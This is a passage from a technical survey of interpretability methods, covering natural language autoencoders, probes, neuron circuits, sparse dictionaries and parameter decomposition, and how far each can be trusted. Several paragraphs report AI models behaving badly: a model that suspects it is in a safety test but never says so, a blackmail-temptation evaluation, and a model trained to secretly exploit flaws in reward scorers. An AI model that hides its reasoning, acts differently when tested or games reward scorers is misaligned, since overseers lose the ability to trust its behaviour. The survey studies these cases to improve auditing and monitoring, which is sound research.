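Text inversion alone can't explain this result, because the descriptions were more useful than the full text for identifying the author's native language. But the target may not have already inferred that language. The verbaliser is a differently trained copy of Qwen, and it may have learned to draw conclusions from traces of style that ordinary Qwen doesn't draw. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that Qwen didn't use.

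Every score rose in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen did arithmetic it didn't write out, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training favours details that help rebuild the activation over details that would help an auditor. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but the judge could only check claims against the text, so it couldn't check claims about the model's reasoning.

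Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim indirectly. Their NLA sometimes described Claude Opus 4.6 as suspecting that it was in a safety test. Such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote down its suspicion. They became more common when the researchers steered the activations towards awareness of testing and tended to become rarer when the prompts were more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But a state that only detects artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same results, so these checks don't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

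The explainer's own knowledge makes another success harder to interpret. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented documents about flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and had been trained to exploit those flaws in secret. Auditing agents with an NLA could find this cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. But the researchers had built the NLA from the altered model, so the NLA's weights already contained traces of the documents. This makes little difference to an auditor who wants to discover the secret, but it weakens the evidence that the secret was in a particular activation. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the scoring systems, which is one sign that the activation contributed.

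### Training the model to be readable

In July 2026, Dingeto proposed changing the target instead of the explainer. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target during training, each of which reads chosen content from a hidden layer. The target then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets how much readability counts. The predictors have no text in which to hide a private code. To check that they and the target had not merely adapted to each other, Dingeto measured decodability with new probes.

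In the artificial scenes, new NLAs then described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. On the pretrained model Pythia-160M, new probes that detected whether certain words had occurred reached an AUROC of 0.95 or more, compared with about 0.8 without RECAP. The verbaliser still stated the content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, but probes could catch many of its errors. When an adversary added false claims to descriptions while keeping their reconstruction scores high, a probe detected the false claims with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP.

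RECAP makes content decodable, but the target may not use it. The extra loss rewards the target for storing the chosen words whether or not its later layers need them, so a probe could confirm a claim about something that has no influence on the output. Someone also has to choose the content in advance and have correct labels for it, which is easy for words in a text and much harder for a motive.

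### Use in practice

These tools are most convincing as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that no one would have thought to ask an oracle about this, and that a question about Russian might have prompted a "yes".

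They also tested some descriptions by intervention. In one description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote a couplet. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. As with other steering, this shows that the model responds to the added direction, but it doesn't confirm every claim in the original description.

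Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (NLAs), introduced the method as one that "does speak for itself". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, and testing the resulting hypotheses with other methods. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs are already common in pre-release model audits. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* called direct monitoring of activations increasingly urgent, because newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

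A monitor can tolerate some false alarms if people investigate each one, but when a description leaves something out, nobody is prompted to investigate. In a test that tempted Claude Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

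## How can an explainer be built from the model's own operations?

A language model that describes activations in English has far more knowledge and computing power than the layer it describes. The opposite approach limits an explainer to the operations that the explained model performs.

### A probe shaped like an attention head

In 2020, Pimentel, Valvoda and others argued that researchers should use the best probe they can train. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes that, to estimate how much information a component could extract from the activations it receives, researchers should give the probe exactly that component's architecture. In terms of V-information, the family V of probes is then all the functions that the component could compute with some setting of its weights.

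A model's final layer forms weighted sums and turns them into probabilities, so the matching probe is an ordinary linear one. Pimentel and colleagues applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that work on several words at once. A head gives each pair of words a score

αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ) · (Qrⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two words' activations and K and Q are matrices of weights. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each word i. The probe does the same with its own K and Q, which start out random, and training adjusts them to predict the sentence's syntax tree, that is, which word each word depends on. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. If a sentence had only two possible trees, with products of 0.4 and 0.1, the first would have a probability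 of 0.8.

A separate estimate with a deep network put the total information about an English sentence's tree at 31.2 bits, enough to pick one of about 2.5 billion equally likely trees. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. It extracted much less from an untrained copy of BERT, so its success depended on something training had added to the activations.

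Pimentel and colleagues also tried a weaker probe, modelled on earlier work, in which K and Q had to be equal. This constraint means the score for "i depends on j" always equals the score for "j depends on i". The probe recovered at most 23 bits, so researchers who relied on it would have underestimated what an attention head can extract.

When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's own heads into the same formula, no head came close to reproducing the trees. They therefore describe their result as what a head could extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract. BERT might still use syntax by spreading it over several heads.

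### The same architecture with different weights

The principle can distinguish the two networks with the bits a and b, although their activations are identical, because the probe's form depends on each network's later layers. In the network that outputs 2a + b, the later layers are a single weighted sum, so a probe modelled on them correctly fails to find XOR. In the network that computes XOR, they are two ReLUs followed by a weighted sum, so a probe modelled on them correctly finds it.

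Now consider a third network, which computes

2ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

Since a and b are never negative, the output is again 2a + b. But this network has the same architecture as the one that computes XOR, so the matching probe gets XOR right in all four cases, even though the later layers don't compute XOR with their current weights. Matching the architecture therefore removes only some of the false positives. To remove the rest, an explainer must also use the network's own weights.

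### Back to the neurons

The simplest parts that have the network's own weights are its neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer multiplies a fixed vector by its value and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers moved from neurons to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

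Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should have used the neurons' activations instead of the feed-forward layer's output, which is computed after the layer's last matrix has mixed the neurons together. One could rotate the coordinates of that output and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the network's behaviour, so a single coordinate has no special meaning. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Using activations instead of outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller.

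The test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the highest-ranked ones. In the test, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average value over the dataset. They then computed

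faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average lead of the right verb form over the wrong one. M is the intact model, C the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ the model with every neuron at its average. If the lead is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 95%. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the circuit's neurons, which should destroy the lead if the circuit contains everything that matters.

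Ranking the neurons requires an estimate of how much each one affects the lead. When ranked with integrated gradients, neurons did somewhat worse than SAE latents. A better method, *RelP*, replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line that gives the right value for the current input. Llama's nonlinear function is x × σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the function's value is 1.76. Multiplying x by the true derivative, 1.09, gives 2.18, which overstates the contribution. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.88 and gets 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. It needs one backward pass through the model, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

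With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which makes it about as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents. The comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the SAE's error (the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct), and neurons leave no such error. However, the 200 neurons account only for the choice between two verb forms, because the averages preserve anything the test sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb at that point.

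Arora and colleagues then asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used a cross-layer transcoder to find the same groups in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" neurons didn't alter its top answer. The simple diagram of these groups also leaves out the other 234 neurons. A language model wrote the descriptions, so naming the neurons brings the explainer's own knowledge back into the explanation.

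### How many jobs does a neuron have?

If most neurons do one thing, researchers may not need dictionaries at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two *poles*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. Between 2% and 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

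The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" later in training, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. But people can find a link between almost any two phrases, so some of the order a judge sees in the neuron may come from the judge. Watching the neuron change during training is better evidence, because it shows how one use grew out of another. Cammarata says the percentages also depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations one counts, and warns against relying on a single score.

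*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested neuron descriptions by prediction. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description of only the general topic could pass it. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The paper found that most neurons had one dominant role, but that some really did have several.

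In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. In about 1% or less of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at the same time*.

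The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. A neuron could do unrelated jobs on different inputs without doing two at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

Their readout, the *J-lens*, is built from the model itself. It measures how later values respond to small changes in an activation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy responses that corrupt this average, and describe a newer version that mostly discards them. An average can also miss what a neuron does on one unusual input, so the 1% depends partly on the lens.

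Even if each neuron is easy to read by itself, a model may use too many for a person to read. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in part of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, and they left the one network that processes every token untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and counted the neurons each one needed. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, and no one can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction. The post didn't test the claim about jobs, so this result doesn't contradict it.

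Neurons can be useful without a complete explanation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also by Shone and Dunlap (2026), reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, which can combine any information that separates the labels.

### Dictionaries trained on what the later layers do

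Another way to bring in the model's own weights is to keep the SAE and change its goal. An ordinary SAE has to rebuild everything in an activation, whether or not the model uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead put the SAE's output back into the frozen model and ran the remaining layers. Training minimised

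KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ zᵢ

where y is the model's original prediction and ŷ its prediction with the SAE in place. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The second term is the usual penalty on active latents.

The network that outputs 2a + b shows both the attraction and the danger. If its layer also holds a third bit that the output ignores, an ordinary SAE needs a latent for that bit and an end-to-end SAE doesn't. But the end-to-end SAE could also turn the activation (a, b) into

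(a + b/2, 0)

The output is still 2(a + b/2) = 2a + b, but the SAE uses only one latent where a faithful description of (1, 1) needs two, which lowers the penalty. The bit b no longer appears in the description, and its effect reaches the output through a's weight.

Braun and colleagues expected such detours and tried a second version of the method, which also penalises differences from the original activations in all later layers. These are three SAEs for the middle of GPT-2 Small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

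| What the SAE had to preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's prediction | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The prediction and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new versions needed far fewer active latents than the ordinary SAE, which suggests that the ordinary SAE uses many latents for patterns that matter little for the prediction. But when the SAE had to preserve only the prediction, the activations in later layers differed much more from the original ones, so the model was probably computing its answers differently. Training this version from a different random start also produced quite different latents. The version that preserved later activations largely corrected both problems, and its latents were at least as easy to interpret as the ordinary SAE's. The new versions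 took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary SAE.

Matching later activations still doesn't guarantee that the latents are the parts the model itself uses. A latent for "red square" preserves everything later layers compute, even if those layers use colour and shape separately. The end-to-end goal helps remove information the model doesn't use, but it doesn't show how the model divides the information it does use.

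### Taking the weights apart

*Parameter decomposition* divides the model's weights instead of its activations. The first version was attribution-based, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach easier to scale. The latest version, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), was the first to decompose a full language model.

It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

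W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part measures the activation along one direction, vᵢ, and writes the result along another, uᵢ. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A leftover matrix makes up any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights. In the network that outputs 2a + b, the weights (2, 1) split naturally into (2, 0) and (0, 1). No part can compute XOR, because each part only multiplies a weighted sum of a and b by a constant.

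A good decomposition needs few parts on any one input. A second neural network, trained alongside the parts, gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. The method then multiplies each part by a number anywhere between g and 1, so a part can disappear if its g is 0 but stays unchanged if its g is 1. The model's prediction should hardly change, whichever numbers in these ranges the method uses.

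Removing all the unneeded parts together is not a sufficient test. Suppose we add two useless parts, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), to the weights of the small network. They cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing only the first lowers the output by 3 whenever a is 1. Stochastic parameter decomposition tests random combinations of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination.

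They decomposed a model with 67 million parameters and four layers. About 10,000 parts remained in use, of which 205 were active on an average token. How well the parts reproduced the model depended on how many stayed in place:

| What Bushnaq and colleagues ran | Loss | Training compute at which the original model had the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, without the leftover matrices | 2.72 | 82% |
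| The same, with random reductions of unneeded parts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

With about 2% of the parts, the model predicts text about as well as it did an eighth of the way through training, so the short description leaves out much of what the model learned later.

The adversary, which searches for damaging removals, is a harder test. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps, it was 25, and the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because removing thousands of parts that each have a negligible effect can do great harm if they all shift the output in the same direction. For example, if each of the 9,800 or so unneeded parts shifted a word's score by 0.01, half of them up and half down, removing only one half would shift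 the score by 49. It is unclear how much of the failure comes from negligible effects adding up in this way and how much comes from removing parts that the model needs but the method marked as unneeded.

The decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the standard way, for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both methods on the same goals, although the transcoders then adapted more narrowly to their particular goal. The parts also split into narrower versions less often than transcoder latents did. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the method to decompose attention layers, where they found single computations spread over several heads. To test whether they understood the parts, they edited some by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions in the way they intended.

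The parts consist of the model's own weights, but a separately trained network assigns their importance, and it may use information about the input that the layer never uses. This matters less than it would for a probe, because anyone can check the importance it assigns by removing the parts and running the model.

### One step or many

Copying a component of the model limits what a probe can extract only if that component is itself a bottleneck. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a probe copied from a sufficiently expressive component could extract all the relevant information. A probe as wide as a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small would be larger than the probe that memorised most of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so it would need a control task as much as any other probe.

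The probe and the model can also differ in their training data. Pimentel and colleagues' probe learned from sentences in which people had marked the syntax, and it could devote all its weights to that task. BERT's heads learned from plain text, where syntax is useful only as far as it helps predict words. The probe did not succeed on the untrained copy of BERT, so the labels alone were not enough, but this doesn't show that a head trained on plain text would learn what the probe did.

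A probe that copies a single layer can also be too weak, because the model can use several layers to read a feature. In Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks, for example, a probe with one hidden layer missed nearly everything that another probe could recover by removing one token at a time, as the networks do.

A researcher could instead copy all the remaining layers, but that would make the explainer very expressive. Li, Cotterell and Sachan's trained prefix, which could use every layer of GPT-2, learned most of the random tags. The researcher therefore also has to decide how expressive the explainer should be when choosing how many layers to copy.

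Neurons avoid this problem because their weights are already fixed, but they can divide a computation too finely. In the network that computes XOR, one neuron is active when a is on and b is off, and the other when b is on and a is off. Both descriptions are correct, and switching off either neuron changes the output exactly as its description predicts. Yet neither neuron represents "a differs from b", which appears only when the next layer adds their outputs.
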